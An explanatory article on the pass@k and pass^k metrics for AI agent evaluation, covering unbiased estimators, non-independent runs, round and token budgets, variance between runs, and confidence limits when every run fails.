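# Pass@k for AI agents and the tasks that repeated sampling never solves

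## What does pass@k measure and how is it calculated?

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. Researchers use it to evaluate language models on tasks whose results software can check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation is correct. When k = 1, it is the success rate on a single attempt, and it can be much higher when k is larger. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred. Evaluators have since extended the metric from single answers to agents that work through many steps, and they often treat the score at large k as a measure of what a model can do at all.

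### Agents, runs and graders

Suppose a website lets visitors log in with an empty password. An engineer has written tests that submit empty passwords and fail if the site accepts them. The task is to edit the code so that the tests pass. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a bug of this kind as its example of a coding task.

A language model alone can only write text. To fix the bug it needs tools, so developers place it in a loop. The model issues a command, such as opening a file, then other software executes it and returns the result, and the model issues the next command. A model in such a loop is an agent. The software around it, which supplies the prompts, tools, limits and memory, is the harness. A run is one complete attempt at the task (papers also write "trajectory", "rollout" or "trial"), and the grader is what marks the run as a success or a failure, here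 the tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real problem reports from public Python projects, also uses tests as the grader. A run succeeds only if the failing tests now pass and the tests that passed before still do.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) bases its definitions on the policy, which is the model together with its sampling settings, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. With the policy, harness, environment and grader held fixed, a run scores r = 1 if the grader passes it and r = 0 if the grader fails it. The agent's success probability on a task, p, is the average of r over all possible runs. It depends on the agent, the task and the grader, so a different agent or a stricter set of tests can change p for the same bug. Outcomes vary between repeated runs, but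 p stays the same and can't be observed directly.

### Why the same prompt gives different runs

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The probability of a token with score s is proportional to exp(s/T), so if two tokens have scores one point apart, the higher-scoring one is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn at T = 1 and about 148 times as likely at T = 0.2. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the model choose the same high-scoring tokens more often, while raising it makes the other tokens more likely.

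The model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens already drawn, so a small early difference, such as which file to open first, can change the rest of an agent's run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Runs still varied at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the top token, because rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers batch requests shift the token scores a little. One agent's solve rate at that setting ranged from 18.2% to 21.4% over ten repeats of the benchmark.

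Temperature also changes p itself. That same agent averaged 20.4% at temperature 0 and 31.4% at temperature 1. The best temperature depends on k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues got the highest pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the highest pass@100 at 0.8, because varied attempts help when only one of them has to work. Strictly speaking, pass@1 and pass@100 scores measured at different temperatures describe two different policies.

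### Where the metric comes from

The idea behind pass@k is slightly older than the name. *SPoC* (Kulal et al., 2019) describes a system that translated pseudocode, a program written line by line in plain English, into C++. A model proposed up to 100 translations of each line, and a search procedure combined them into programs, starting with the most probable combination. It compiled and tested each program until one passed or it had used all its trials. The paper defined "success rate at B" as the share of programs solved within B trials. The system solved 44.7% with 100 trials, compared with about 25% using the top candidate alone.

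The search went down a ranked list and, in its better versions, used compiler errors to decide what to try next, so these trials were not independent samples. For 44.8% of the programs in one test set, at least one line had no correct translation among its candidates, so the search could not have solved more than 55.2% of that set even with an unlimited budget.

Chen and colleagues adopted the idea and named it pass@k. They sampled the attempts independently from a single prompt, which makes the mathematics simple. Their benchmark, HumanEval, consisted of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.

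### The formula and its estimator

One run fails with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for a single task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.005, one success in 200 runs on average, a hundred runs have a 39% chance of containing a success.

Since p is unknown, evaluators have to estimate pass@k from runs. They could make exactly k runs and note whether any succeeded, but that gives only a 0 or a 1 for each task, which is a very noisy measurement. Chen and colleagues instead made more runs than they needed (n = 200, for values of k up to 100), counted the c successes among them, and computed

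1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The reasoning behind it is short. From n runs one can pick C(n, k) different groups of k. A group without a success must come entirely from the n − c failed runs, and there are C(n − c, k) such groups. The formula is therefore the share of all groups of k that contain at least one success.

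The estimate is also unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals the true pass@k. Any group of k runs chosen without looking at the results consists of k independent runs, so it contains a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The estimate averages over all such groups, so its expected value is also 1 − (1 − p)^k, even though the groups overlap. The original proof is algebraic. The number of successes i follows a binomial distribution, the product C(n − i, k) · C(n, i) / C(n, k) simplifies to C(n − k, i), and the sum over all i equals (1 − p)^k, the probability that a group has no success.

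Suppose an agent attempts the login bug ten times and fixes it twice, and k = 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 groups of five runs, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain only failures. The estimated pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 ≈ 0.78.

Putting the observed success rate c/n straight into the first formula gives 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 = 0.67 here, which is lower than the unbiased estimate. This shortcut amounts to drawing five runs from the ten *with* replacement, so the same failed run can turn up twice and each draw has an 8/10 chance of being a failure. The unbiased estimator draws without replacement, so the chances of drawing a failure each time are 8/10, 7/9, 6/8, 5/7 and 4/6, because every failure already drawn leaves fewer behind. The shortcut gives a lower figure than the unbiased estimator whenever k is above 1 and the runs include both successes and failures, so it is too low on average.

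The reader may object that if p really is 0.2, then 0.67 is exactly right and 0.78 is too high. That is true of this one result. But an evaluator does not know that p is 0.2, and ten runs of such an agent will often contain some other number of successes:

| Successes in 10 runs | Chance of this count if p = 0.2 | Unbiased estimate of pass@5 | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.107 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.268 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
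| 2 | 0.302 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.201 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.088 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 5 or more | 0.033 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Weighted average | | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The true pass@5 is 0.67. The unbiased estimator gives this value on average, while the shortcut is eight points too low. Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k. A team that uses the shortcut can therefore raise its score just by running the same model more times.

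According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on code written by agents, the n attempts used in the estimator must be independent draws for the same prompt, and n should be fairly large relative to k. The paper mainly criticizes the misuse of n as the number of test cases run on a single program. A figure calculated that way describes how one attempt did on its tests and can't show whether further attempts would succeed.

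### From one task to a benchmark

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of the separate values for its tasks. The order of the steps matters: first compute pass@k for each task, then average. Chen and colleagues print three HumanEval problems on which a single Codex sample succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A benchmark of just these three would look like this:

| Success probability p | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
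|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Benchmark average | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

Putting only the average success rate of 0.36 into the formula gives a pass@10 of 0.99, but the correct figure is 0.63. Milletarì and Kundu warn against pooling success rates this way. Extra attempts raise pass@k a lot for the middling problem, only slightly for the easy one, and very little for the hard one until k is large.

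Two models with the same pass@1 can have different pass@100 scores. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt, while another always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but at k = 100 the first model scores almost 1 and the second still scores 0.5.

Real models also differ in this way, though less starkly. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 45 accounting tasks, with eight runs per model on each task. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, tied at a pass@1 of 0.44, but GPT-5.6 Sol's successes fell on fewer tasks, so its pass@8 was 0.64, compared with 0.76 for GPT-6 Astra. When k equals the number of runs, as here, the estimator reduces to the share of tasks with at least one success, which is called coverage. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at least once on 29 of the 45 tasks,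 and GPT-6 Astra on 34.

The ranking of two models can reverse as k grows. In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) compared a DeepSeek coding model before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The trained version was well ahead at pass@1, but the original overtook it with enough samples. Wang and colleagues attributed this to a loss of variety in the trained model's answers, and saw the same pattern in many, but not all, of the models and benchmarks they tried. In other cases the lead only shrinks. On a set of about 500 business tasks, Milletarì and Kundu found that a fine-tuned version of Qwen-3.8-27b clearly beat the original at pass@1. By k = 5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and by k = 20 the two were almost indistinguishable.

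The value of k determines which tasks decide the score. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025), a different paper with the same main title as the one on agents' code, gives the exact relationship. Let G(τ) be the share of tasks with a success probability of at least τ. Pass@k is then a weighted average of G over all thresholds τ from 0 to 1, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1). At k = 1, all thresholds count equally. At k = 100, about 63% of the weight lies on thresholds below 0.01, so the score mostly reflects how many tasks meet a required success rate of 1% or lower. As k approaches infinity, pass@k approaches the share of tasks with a success probability above zero.

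### Yield and capability

People use pass@k in two ways, the first of which is to measure yield. If a company can generate k candidate solutions to each problem and check them automatically, it needs only one that works, and pass@k is the share of its problems that it will solve. Wang and colleagues point out that this suits code well because tests can show whether a program works, whereas a system that writes poetry would still have to pick out the good poem. Anthropic likewise recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and a stricter measure, the chance that all k runs succeed, for products that have to work every time. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) converts pass@k into the number of problems solved for a given cost, assuming a perfect checker.

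Pass@k depends heavily on the checker that identifies correct samples. A later version of Codex produced at least one correct program in 100 samples for 77.5% of the HumanEval problems. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the sample with the highest average probability per token, without using the tests, they solved 44.5% of the problems. They therefore describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests choose the best of k samples. Users can get that success rate in practice only if they have such an oracle when they use the model.

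The second use of pass@k is to describe what a model can do, even if no one could pick out the successful attempt in practice. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, says that with k above 1 the metric tests "whether the correct reasoning path exists anywhere within the model's output distribution", but measures it at k = 8 to save computation. Eight failed attempts are weak evidence that no such path exists. On a task with p = 0.005, like the hardest of the three Codex problems, eight runs all fail about 96% of the time, so most such tests would count the problem as unsolved even though the model can solve it. Even with p = 0.1, eight runs all fail 43% of the time. Milletarì and Kundu add that pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current policy, and neither predicts nor bounds what the model could do after more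 training.

An agent can score zero on a task whether its chance of success on each attempt, p, is 0 or one in ten thousand. The difference hardly matters to the company with the automatic checker, which can't sell the task if no attempt succeeds, but it is central to a claim about the agent's ability.

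## What changes when each attempt is a whole agent run?

Success probabilities as low as one in ten thousand may sound contrived, but long tasks produce them easily. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, all of them must go right, and each goes right with the same probability whatever happened before. The success probability of a run is then the per-step probability raised to the power 20:

| Chance that one step goes right | Chance that a 20-step run succeeds | Chance that 64 runs contain a success |
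|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 12% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 52% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 5% |

The agent in the last row gets each step right 70% of the time but succeeds in only about one in 1,250 runs, so an evaluator who makes 64 runs will usually see no successes. If the agent improves to 80% per step, 64 runs will include at least one success about half the time.

### When agents repair their mistakes

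This model treats every wrong step as final, but real agents can read an error message, go back and try something else. If the 70% agent repairs half of its mistakes, each step ends up right 85% of the time. A single run then succeeds 3.9% of the time, and at least one of 64 runs succeeds 92% of the time.

Agents seem to recover from mistakes more often when there is a sign that something has gone wrong. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated survival world, every agent that began to starve eventually found food, and all but one of those that ran short of materials or lost fights recovered. The agents did worse at preparing several stages ahead, where no error prompted them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read and label 95 failed runs. The mistake that led to the failure came at a median of 18% of the way through the run.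 In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the end, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it can't show how often agents recover.

Another test of the model is how success falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of work fitted agents' results on a set of research-engineering tasks, with the minutes measured by how long a human would take. The task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, h, would then be its half-life. Ord gave up this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve. In Hamilton's curve, an agent's success rate on a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power (t/h)^κ. A constant failure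 rate means κ = 1, but Hamilton's estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6.

The difference is large for tasks that agents rarely solve. On a task ten times as long as h, the constant rate gives a success probability of 0.1%, while κ = 0.6 gives 6.3%. With 64 runs, the chance of at least one success is 6% under the constant rate and 98% under κ = 0.6. The better fit doesn't prove that agents recover from mistakes, because Ord's data pool many tasks, and a mix of easy and hard tasks will show a declining failure rate even if the rate on each task is constant.

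Other data show the opposite, with success falling faster than compounding predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs by ten models, found that the Qwen3 30B model solved 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where compounding predicts 33.0%. The paper suggests that agents persist in their errors, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a run that has already failed can't fail again. Either the long tasks had harder steps, or agents that hadn't yet made a fatal error became more likely to make one. Across all ten models, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, then rose slightly to 52.1% on very long ones, where compounding predicts a further fall.

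*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that per-step accuracy within runs dropped from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. The first error tended to come about a third of the way in, and agents rarely recovered from it, so many of the later steps come from runs that had already gone wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls independent compounding a useful null model that nobody has confirmed as a law. The model can show why tiny success probabilities are common, but evaluators can't use it to calculate p for a particular agent and task.

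### A limit on the length of each run

Unlike a single answer, which ends when the model stops writing, an agent run could go on almost indefinitely. Evaluators therefore limit how long a run may last, and an agent can fail a task because the limit is too low. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, add this limit to the metric. PASS@(k,T) is the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds when each run may have at most T rounds with the environment, such as T searches. Here T is the interaction budget, not the temperature. For each value of T, they make n runs, count the successes, and apply the usual estimator for pass@k. At T = 0 the agent can't use its tools, so PASS@(k,T) is ordinary pass@k.

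The paper's example is a question about the nationality of a film's director. The first search finds the director's name, which the agent needs to write the second search. An agent limited to one search per run never gets to the second step, so its probability of success is zero, even over a million runs.

In practice the line is less sharp. Zhai and colleagues gave a small Qwen model 100 questions of this two-step kind and 100 comparison questions, which call for two separate searches that don't depend on each other. The model searched a collection of ten paragraphs per question, two of them relevant, and made 64 runs at each value of T. These are the scores before any further training:

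| T | Two-step, k = 1 | Two-step, k = 64 | Comparison, k = 1 | Comparison, k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.307 | 0.67 | 0.277 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.341 | 0.76 | 0.316 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.359 | 0.76 | 0.201 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.363 | 0.77 | 0.186 | 0.82 |

With one search per run, the agent still solved 67 of the 100 questions that are supposed to need two. It can't have known many of the answers, since it solved only three without searching. But when there are only ten paragraphs, a single query can find the second one the agent needs directly, and a page about a film may make the director's nationality easy to guess. The argument is certain to hold only when neither is possible, for example if the answer is a long random number in a file whose name the agent must first read in another file.

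### Can a larger limit lower the score?

Zhai and colleagues claim that PASS@(k,T) can never fall as the round limit T rises. Their proof is that a run that finishes correctly within two rounds would also succeed with a limit of five, since the agent would leave three rounds unused. Yet in their results, the score on comparison questions at k = 1 falls from 0.316 at T = 2 to 0.186 at T = 5. Each figure averages 6,400 runs, so chance accounts for less than about one percentage point of the drop.

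The proof assumes that the agent acts the same way whatever the limit is. That holds if an evaluator makes one set of long runs and works out afterwards which would have finished under a lower limit. Zhai and colleagues instead made new runs for each T. An agent that knows it has two searches left may plan differently from one with five. A harness may also force an answer when the limit is reached. Under a low limit, an agent that would have kept searching, and perhaps abandoned the right answer, then has to answer early. The prompt in the paper doesn't mention the limit, which makes the second explanation more likely here.

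At k = 64, the comparison scores hardly change between T = 1 and T = 5, so raising the limit mostly made the agent less reliable on questions it could still sometimes solve. Even so, an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can solve a task at all should count successes at every limit tested.

### Larger token budgets

Evaluators of coding and security agents often limit the total number of tokens instead of the number of rounds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested larger token budgets with the security company Irregular and reported the results in March 2026 in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI let agents use up to 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. When a run became too long for the model to process at once, software condensed its earlier parts. Recent models benefited from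 budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual and solved some tasks for the first time. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely.

AISI's July follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, gives a more extreme case. "The Last Ones" is a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. The number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled human would need: thousands for a one-minute task, millions for an hour, and billions for a week. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. When every attempt at one of those tasks fails, the budget may be more responsible than the agent's ability.

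The most detailed data come from McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, who tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five runs per task in each condition. On five of the benchmarks they compared the budgets that evaluators usually allow with much larger ones, averaging over six models:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
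|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens the agent had used in each run when it first gave a correct answer, and they counted the run as a success at all larger budgets. Their curves therefore can't fall. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, recommends this design because it compares budgets on the same runs, which removes chance differences between budgets. But the design can't detect the kind of drop that appeared in the search experiment.

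The agent in this study could also submit up to 999 answers per run, and the run succeeded if any one was correct. In half of the runs on these five benchmarks, the agent received feedback from the harness on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it, so these success rates aren't comparable with a pass@1 score that allows one submission.

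More tokens don't always help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger token budget barely improved one model's results on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Some agents also leave most of their budget unused. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave each run 5 million tokens, but one agent concluded that its workload contained 49 items when it contained millions, submitted 49 answers, and stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

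### One long run or ten short ones?

An evaluator can put a fixed total budget into one long run or spread it over several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run at the largest budget with ten runs at a tenth of that budget each. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs scored much higher, at 0.61 against 0.42. They were only slightly ahead on FrontierMath (0.65 against 0.63) and SWE-Bench Pro (0.70 against 0.67), and at lower total budgets the single long run scored higher on both. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run.

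This fits the distinction between k and T. Expert questions need little interaction, so starting over repeats almost no work. An agent repairing software must first read the code and run tests in every new run. If each run ends before the repair is finished, adding runs won't help.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k rewards an agent for a single success. Its counterpart, pass^k (read "pass-hat-k"), is the probability that all k runs succeed. For one task it equals p^k. Given n runs with c successes, the unbiased estimate is

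C(c, k) / C(n, k),

the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. For a benchmark, evaluators average this over the tasks, as they do with pass@k. At k = 1 the two measures are equal, and as k grows, pass@k rises while pass^k falls. The agent that fixed the login bug in two of ten runs has an estimated pass@2 of 1 − 28/45 = 0.38 and a pass^2 of 1/45 = 0.02.

Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, shows how differently the two can rank the same agents. The benchmark has 50 tasks in two simulated banks, such as reconciling records or making payments that need approval. In 25 of them the agent also deals with a simulated employee, who supplies information and changes instructions along the way. Each of four models made eight runs per task, 1,600 in all. These are the results for the 25 tasks with the employee:

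| Model | No successes | 1 to 7 successes | 8 successes | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 3 | 22 | 0 | 36.5% | 88% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6 | 18 | 1 | 36.5% | 76% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 16 | 2 | 44.0% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 11 | 9 | 5 | 42.5% | 56% | 20% |

With eight runs, pass@8 is the share of tasks outside the first column, and pass^8 is the share in the third. Grok has the highest pass@8 because it solved nearly every task at least once, but the lowest pass^8 because it solved none of them every time. On most tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded either in all eight runs or in none. A bank would prefer GPT-6.1 Sol for the tasks it solves reliably. Grok's record is more informative about what an agent might manage with some luck.

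The eleven tasks that GPT-6.1 Sol never solved can't all be impossible, since Grok failed only three. On one of the other 25 tasks, all 32 runs by the four models scored zero and failed a check on how much money was available to pay suppliers. In the run that Rupawalla traced, the agent read how much of a loan the customer had already drawn but left that amount out of the calculation.

The gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every time widens with more runs. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once and 11% every time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of its runs and solved 47.5% of the tasks every time.

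### How much do results vary between runs?

Bjarnason and colleagues collected their 60,000 runs by making ten complete passes through SWE-bench Verified with each of twelve setups, which differ in model, harness or temperature. Depending on the setup, the best of the ten passes scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst. A team that makes one pass with an old agent and one with a new agent can therefore measure a gain of two or three points even if the new agent is no better. At the typical level of variation, reliably detecting a true gain of two points takes about nine passes per agent, and detecting a gain of one point takes 36.

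Results for a single task vary much more than a benchmark score, which averages out luck over hundreds of tasks. One setup had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, so it solved many tasks on some runs but not on others. In one example, two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent searched only the file where it assumed the code would be, and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

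### Why agents get so few runs

Chen and colleagues could generate 200 short programs for every problem in HumanEval, but an agent run costs far more. In AISI's tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive just under $60. At $10 each, 200 runs would cost $2,000 for one task and $142,000 for 71 tasks, the size of AISI's collection of short hacking exercises. Five runs of each of the 71 tasks would cost $3,550.

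Evaluators have mostly settled for a few runs per task. McFadyen and colleagues used five, *Bank-World* used eight, and *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a security benchmark, used at most two, citing cost as the reason. The estimator can't give a pass@k for k larger than the number of runs, n, so five runs can't yield a pass@10. Larger token budgets make the problem worse, because the money spent on making one run longer could have paid for more runs.

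### When runs are not independent

The formulas for pass@k and pass^k assume that runs are independent and have the same success probability. This is easy to arrange when a model answers the same prompt many times, but an agent can change its environment in ways that affect later runs. If the task is to issue a refund and the first run issues it, a second run on the same database may start with the refund already issued or the customer no longer eligible. Li and colleagues therefore reset the database before every run and give each run its own tool session. They warn that pass@k becomes unreliable if runs share database rows, stored tool results or side effects.

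Memory has a similar effect. In *CyberGym-E2E*, agents that failed a task got a second attempt with feedback from the first, which raised the success rate by 5 to 7 percentage points. This is a sensible way to use an agent, but the result isn't pass@2, because the second attempt depends on the first. Without the feedback, most tasks that failed once failed again. A second failure is likely even when the runs are independent, because tasks that fail the first time include a larger share of hard ones.

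Shared conditions can distort pass@k more than runs directly influencing each other. Suppose all runs in a batch use the same stored search results, and there is a 50% chance that these lack a page the agent needs. The agent succeeds 60% of the time with the page and never without it, so its average success rate is 30%. The formula gives a pass@10 of 97%, but the true figure for ten runs in one batch is 50%, because half of all batches lack the page and can't contain a success. An evaluator whose batch lacks the page would see only failures, even after a thousand more runs with the same search results, and wouldn't learn that the agent solves the task most of the time when the page is there. A website that changes or a service that breaks down during the test can also affect many runs at once.

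## What does a row of failures prove?

Suppose n independent runs on a task all fail. With c = 0, the estimator from the first section becomes 1 − C(n, k)/C(n, k), which is 0 for every k up to n. The estimate is the same after eight failures as after ten thousand, although ten thousand failures are much stronger evidence.

The usual ways of estimating a margin of error don't help here. The bootstrap repeatedly draws a set of n results at random, with replacement, from the observed ones and measures how much the score varies from set to set. If every observed result is a failure, every redrawn set contains only failures, so the score doesn't vary. The textbook standard error, √(r(1 − r)/n) for an observed success rate r, is also zero. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) criticizes pass@k partly because its variance has no simple formula and standard intervals can shrink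 to zero width in small samples.

### The highest success probability that fits the failures

Failures do make high values of p implausible. An agent with p = 0.5 fails eight runs in a row only 0.4% of the time. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, set the chance of n failures to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/n)

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the exact 95% upper confidence limit. If p were any higher, n straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. For large n, the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To derive it, take logarithms of the first line to get n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right side is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so p is about 3/n.

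| Failures in a row (n) | Exact 95% limit on p | 3/n | Chance of this row if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 38% | 92% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 90% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 4.7% | 53% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% | practically 0 |

The rule is common in medicine, where doctors want to know how safe a treatment is if nothing has gone wrong so far. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations. None reported a patient losing a limb or dying because of damage to a major blood vessel, but the upper limit on that risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require the rule to be applied to drug side effects that never appeared in trials.

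If the success probability p is at its 95% upper confidence limit, n runs have a 5% chance of all failing, and so a 95% chance of at least one success. An evaluator who sees n failures therefore reports a pass@n of 0, while the true pass@n could be as high as 95%. More runs lower the limit on p, but pass@n then covers more attempts, so its limit stays at 95%. The limit is lower for pass@k when k is smaller than n, where it equals 1 − 0.05^(k/n). To show with 95% confidence that pass@64 is below 5%, an evaluator would need about 3,700 failures in a row.

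An evaluator can use the same formula to decide in advance how many runs to make. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use it to plan small clinical trials. If up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug lose some hearing, and seven patients given an added treatment lose none, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the treatment brings the rate below 31%. For an agent, showing with 95% confidence that p is below 1% takes 299 failures in a row, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. At $10 per run, those tests would cost about $3,000 and $30,000 for a single task.

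### Zeros that come and go

The last column of the table shows how often a solvable task ends up with no successes. An agent that succeeds in 1% of runs will fail all 64 runs 53% of the time. If an evaluator repeats the whole test, they will reach a different conclusion on whether the agent can solve the task about half the time, even though the agent hasn't changed.

Chance may explain a result in the search experiment by Zhai and colleagues. As a control, they gave the model 100 mathematics problems without tools, before and after training it to search. Each version solved 84 problems at least once in 64 runs, but each solved three that the other did not. The training included no mathematics, and a few problems with success probabilities around 1% would be enough to produce this difference by chance.

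In a large benchmark, some tasks that the agent can solve will have no successes by chance. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of success on each of 500 tasks and makes 64 runs on each. About 19 tasks will have no successes. If the evaluator then states that p is below 4.6% for each of those 19, all 19 statements are wrong. The 95% confidence level applies to a task chosen before the test, not to the tasks that turned out worst. A simple correction is to divide the allowed 5% error rate by the number of tasks, which here raises the limit for a zero-success task from 4.6% to 13%.

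The limit also assumes independent runs with the same p, so it doesn't hold for a batch of runs that share stored search results.

### How much depends on prior knowledge

A confidence limit is based on how unusual the failures would be for a given p. Many people would rather know how likely each value of p is, given the failures. Bayesian statistics can be used to calculate this, but it requires a prior, which specifies how likely each value was before the test. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n failures, the probability density at p becomes (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. The probability that p lies below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)) is then 95%, and the average value of p is 1/(n + 2). For 64 failures, these figures are 4.5% and 1.5%. The 95% point is almost the same as the confidence limit, but this agreement is a little misleading.

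A uniform prior is a strong assumption for a hard task, because it gives a 50% chance that the agent succeeds more than half the time. Many successes and failures would soon outweigh this assumption, but it matters a great deal when there are no successes. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, compared the uniform prior with others that also favor neither success nor failure but put more weight near 0 and 1. After ten failures, the uniform prior gives a 95% probability that the success rate is below 24%, while the others can bring that limit arbitrarily close to zero. After 64 failures, the limit is 4.5% with the uniform prior and 2.9% with the Jeffreys prior, a widely used prior of this kind.

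Real prior knowledge can have a larger effect. In an example that Winkler and colleagues discuss, 167 patients received a new contrast agent for X-rays and none had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk. But the old contrast agent was known to cause such reactions in 0.15% of patients. A prior centered on that rate, with a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%, lowers the limit to 0.11%. For an AI agent, similar knowledge could come from related tasks or, as Hariri and colleagues suggest, from an older version of the model.

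By default, Hariri and colleagues use a uniform prior for each task separately, which gives odd results on very hard benchmarks. If an agent fails eight runs on each of 100 tasks, the method estimates its average success rate at 10%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Yet an agent with an average success rate of 10% would have essentially no chance of failing all 800 runs. This does no harm to their main aim, ranking models, because the prior leaves the order unchanged.

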